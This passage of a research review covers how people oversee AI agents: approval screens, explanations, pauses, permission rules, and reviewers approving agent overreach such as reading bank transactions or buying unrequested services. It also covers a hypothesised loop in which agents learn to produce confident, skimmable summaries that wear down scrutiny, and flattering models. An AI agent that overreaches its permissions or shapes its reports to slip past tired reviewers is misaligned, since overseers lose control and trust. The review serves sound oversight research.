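To test a remedy for careless approval, researchers show people the same proposals with and without the remedy. They compare how many harmful proposals people stop, how many good ones they let through and how long they take. A remedy can improve one of these measures and worsen another. The clearest of the four approval screens that Hossain and colleagues tested, for example, took people about twice as long as the plain prompt. Few studies measure all three, and the best-known ones concern advice from an AI system rather than actions by an agent.

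### Explanations

If an AI system explains its advice, people might notice when the explanation makes no sense and reject the advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 online workers. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI system was about as accurate as people. If it had been much more accurate, people would have done best by following it blindly, and an explanation that merely increased their trust would have seemed to help.

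On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI system 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence level were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words behind the answer, were right 88% of the time. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which makes such explanations a poor aid for reviewers whose job is to stop harmful proposals.

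The book reviews were a partial exception. The explanation raised accuracy on them by 5% even when the AI was wrong, possibly because the AI's mistakes were easy to see and people learned to rely on it less.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest that explanations don't reduce overreliance when checking them takes as much effort as doing the task. They ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some people, it also highlighted its path to that exit, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

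The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, people followed wrong suggestions less often when they could see the path. A written version of the path ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation. In the most obvious version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it never followed a wrong suggestion.

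People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each maze they solved correctly. The bonus in the greenhouse gas experiment had no such effect, but anyone can check a maze with enough effort.

The maze explanations were unusually helpful because every wrong one contained visible proof of the error. An agent that proposes a harmful command may give a reason with no visible flaw. Still, the maze result is consistent with the success of the clearest approval screen, which saved reviewers from working out what an action would do.

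### Forced pauses

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think before they accepted advice. They analysed the answers of 199 online workers who looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to ask for them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first. The three kinds of pause worked about equally well, so the researchers combined them:

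| When the AI had the wrong ingredient | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Advice after a pause | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The pauses reduced the damage from wrong advice by a little under half. Over all the questions, however, people chose the right ingredient about equally often with a pause (57%) and without one (56%). These figures imply that the pauses made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right, lowering their share of correct choices from about 72% to 67%.

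Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is wrong. If the same rates held when only one suggestion in 100 was wrong, a pause would cause about 25 new mistakes for each one it prevented. The pause would then be worthwhile only where following wrong advice does far more damage than rejecting good advice, as it can with an agent's most destructive commands.

People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose designs by user ratings could therefore easily pick one that protects people badly.

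*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) reports similar findings from later research. Explanations often barely affect overreliance, while making people deliberate can reduce it. Explanations seem to work better when people ask for them or when a system has just done something unexpected.

### Displays of an agent's steps

The record of an agent's steps is also a kind of explanation, but it can be long and repetitive. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people use such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

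In the opening study, people gave tasks to Microsoft's Magentic-UI agent and checked the results. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them found the correct answer.

The researchers then tried three shorter summaries of finished tasks. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow, but it can hide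 a mistake within a step.

For the last study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record and compared this display with the usual one. Each person judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgments out of 48. But the paper's figures imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole gain came from accepting two more correct answers.

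People who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. With so few people, this difference could be due to chance. When people missed an error, their confidence in their judgment averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The evidence for this increase is slightly stronger, though the effect could still be very small.

The checklist may have caused the false confidence. The researchers based it on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a green tick. They acknowledge that the ticks may have reassured people.

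### Agents on manipulative web pages

Some companies design web pages to push visitors into choices they would not otherwise make, for example with a box that shares their data unless they untick it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a person can protect an agent from such pages. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others. Each task used one of 16 manipulative designs. People oversaw the agent by watching a recording of its work. They could let the recording run to show approval or skip it to show disagreement.

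Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when overseeing the agent. According to the paper's text, oversight improved outcomes in 14 of the 16 tasks, but the paper's results show an improvement in 10, no change in four and a worse outcome in two.

Much of the improvement may have come from the agent rather than its overseers. When Operator worked unsupervised in an earlier part of the study, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five, people who oversaw it avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average, which is better than the 33% they managed alone, but the manipulation still often worked.

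People often protected themselves by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Tang and colleagues counted this as a success if it avoided the manipulation, but they did not measure how much useful work people gave up by leaving tasks unfinished.

Overseeing the agent also seems to have narrowed people's attention. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected and missed manipulation elsewhere on the page. Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. People reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they oversaw and 59% of those they did alone, although that difference could be due to chance.

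### Rules set in advance

Before an agent starts, a person can also decide what it may do. A rule against deleting files still works when the person who set it has stopped paying attention.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compares rules that users write in advance with two other arrangements. Ting Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were needed for the day's tasks and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

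One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. Another 44 had help from a model, which allowed eight of the necessary actions and passed the other three to the person, along with all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 people set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these four categories and went ahead automatically.

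| | Approving every action | Model's review | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with the model's review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the number of prompts but did not reliably save time. Nearly all necessary actions went ahead in every group.

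The rules had so little effect because most of them only postponed the decision. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The seven cases of overreach gave the 35 people a total of 245 chances to stop an overreaching action. The "ask" rules turned 199 of these into prompts, and people approved 133 of them. The "allow" rules let another 15 through, and the "never" rules blocked 31. People had therefore explicitly approved about nine in ten of the overreaching actions that went ahead.

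The approval rates in the table are not fully comparable, because people with rules never saw a prompt for an action that a rule had already settled. Someone who had banned all spending, for example, had no chance to refuse the lounge pass. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if people with rules had refused all 46 actions their rules settled, they would have approved 54% of the overreach, compared with 40% among people who judged every action. The gap also remains without the call to the airport, which nearly everyone approved.

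It is unclear why people with rules were more willing to approve, because the three arrangements differed in several ways at once. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risks. People in all three groups felt similarly in control, although those with rules had stopped the least overreach.

Participants' earlier answers were also a poor guide to what they later approved. Before the simulated day, they said whether they would want an agent to take certain actions. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule later triggered a prompt for an overreaching action to which the participant had answered "never". Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

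The results are more encouraging for rules that decide in advance whether an action is allowed. A "never" rule stopped every action it covered, but the 16 such rules also blocked 11 necessary actions. Reading private information was the easiest action to ban, because none of the day's tasks required it, yet only 10 of the 35 participants banned it. Participants could not know what the agent would need later, so "ask" may have seemed sensible.

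Yan later added people to the group with rules, but they do not explain that group's weaker result. Among the 94 people from the original random sample, the gap between rules and approving every action was 25 points.

In a real product, a rule also works only if the software recognises which actions it covers. Yan tested a language model that sorted agents' tools into categories by their descriptions. Under simulated "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The main study avoided this problem because Yan had sorted all the actions in advance.

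Yan suggests narrower rules, such as one that allows messages to a particular person after the user has approved several. For actions that people can undo, the agent could show a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The study did not test either idea.

### Supporting reviewers or asking them less

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a better screen will not be enough, because companies build agents in a way that wears down the people who oversee them. They describe a feedback loop that can arise without anyone intending it. Companies use people's approvals to train agents and to measure how well they work. A tired reviewer approves whatever reads well, and if the company counts that approval as a success, the next version of the agent may produce more confident summaries that are easier to skim. Reviewers would then scrutinise those summaries even less.

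The paper gives evidence for parts of this loop, such as research showing that people prefer and trust models that flatter them. It presents the loop as a possibility and does not show that any company's agent has changed in this way.

The paper proposes changes to reviewers' work as well as to the screen they use. Reviewers could record their own view before they see the agent's, and regularly do some of the work without AI to keep up their skills. Employers could schedule breaks and make sure nobody reviews work they would benefit from approving. They could also plant known errors, or watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Many of the remedies come from research on other kinds of work, and the paper does not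 test how effective they are with agents.

Passi and Singh (2026) also argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents need more than a person in the loop. Passi is an author of both works, so they are not independent.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This reply has some support from the practitioners who told Salerno and colleagues that they had become less careful over time. Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, arguing that explanations can be wrong and that worn-down reviewers are unlikely to study them.

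The opposing view is that people are bad at routine checking, so companies should leave it to a model and ask people only about rare, important decisions. The strongest evidence for this is Anthropic's experiment, in which the automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the paid testers did.

A model could also screen actions so that a larger share of the remaining prompts are for harmful ones. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the model passes 83% of harmful actions and 0.4% of harmless ones to a person. These are the rates at which Anthropic's check blocked actions in its March tests. The person would get about five prompts for every 1,000 actions, and about one in six would be for a harmful action. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so they should miss fewer of the harmful actions they review.

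Yan's results give reason for doubt. The model's review removed eight harmless prompts, which raised the share of overreach among the prompts from 39% to 70%. The model sent people every case of overreach, yet they approved 46% of them, slightly more than people who had judged every action. If the model had blocked every action it asked about, it would have stopped all of the overreach, but also three necessary actions, including booking the ride to the airport. Some people may also have wanted the extra help, which a model can't find out without asking.

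Handing the routine checks to the model also means that nobody reviews the harmful actions it wrongly allows. People who are seldom asked get little practice, as Bainbridge warned.

Like the opposing side, Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for anything that needs no judgment, and want to save people's attention for decisions that do. The two sides differ mainly in how much support they think people need to make those decisions well. Yan's participants finished the whole study in about 11 minutes, so their answers can't show whether people would stay alert to a few important prompts a week.
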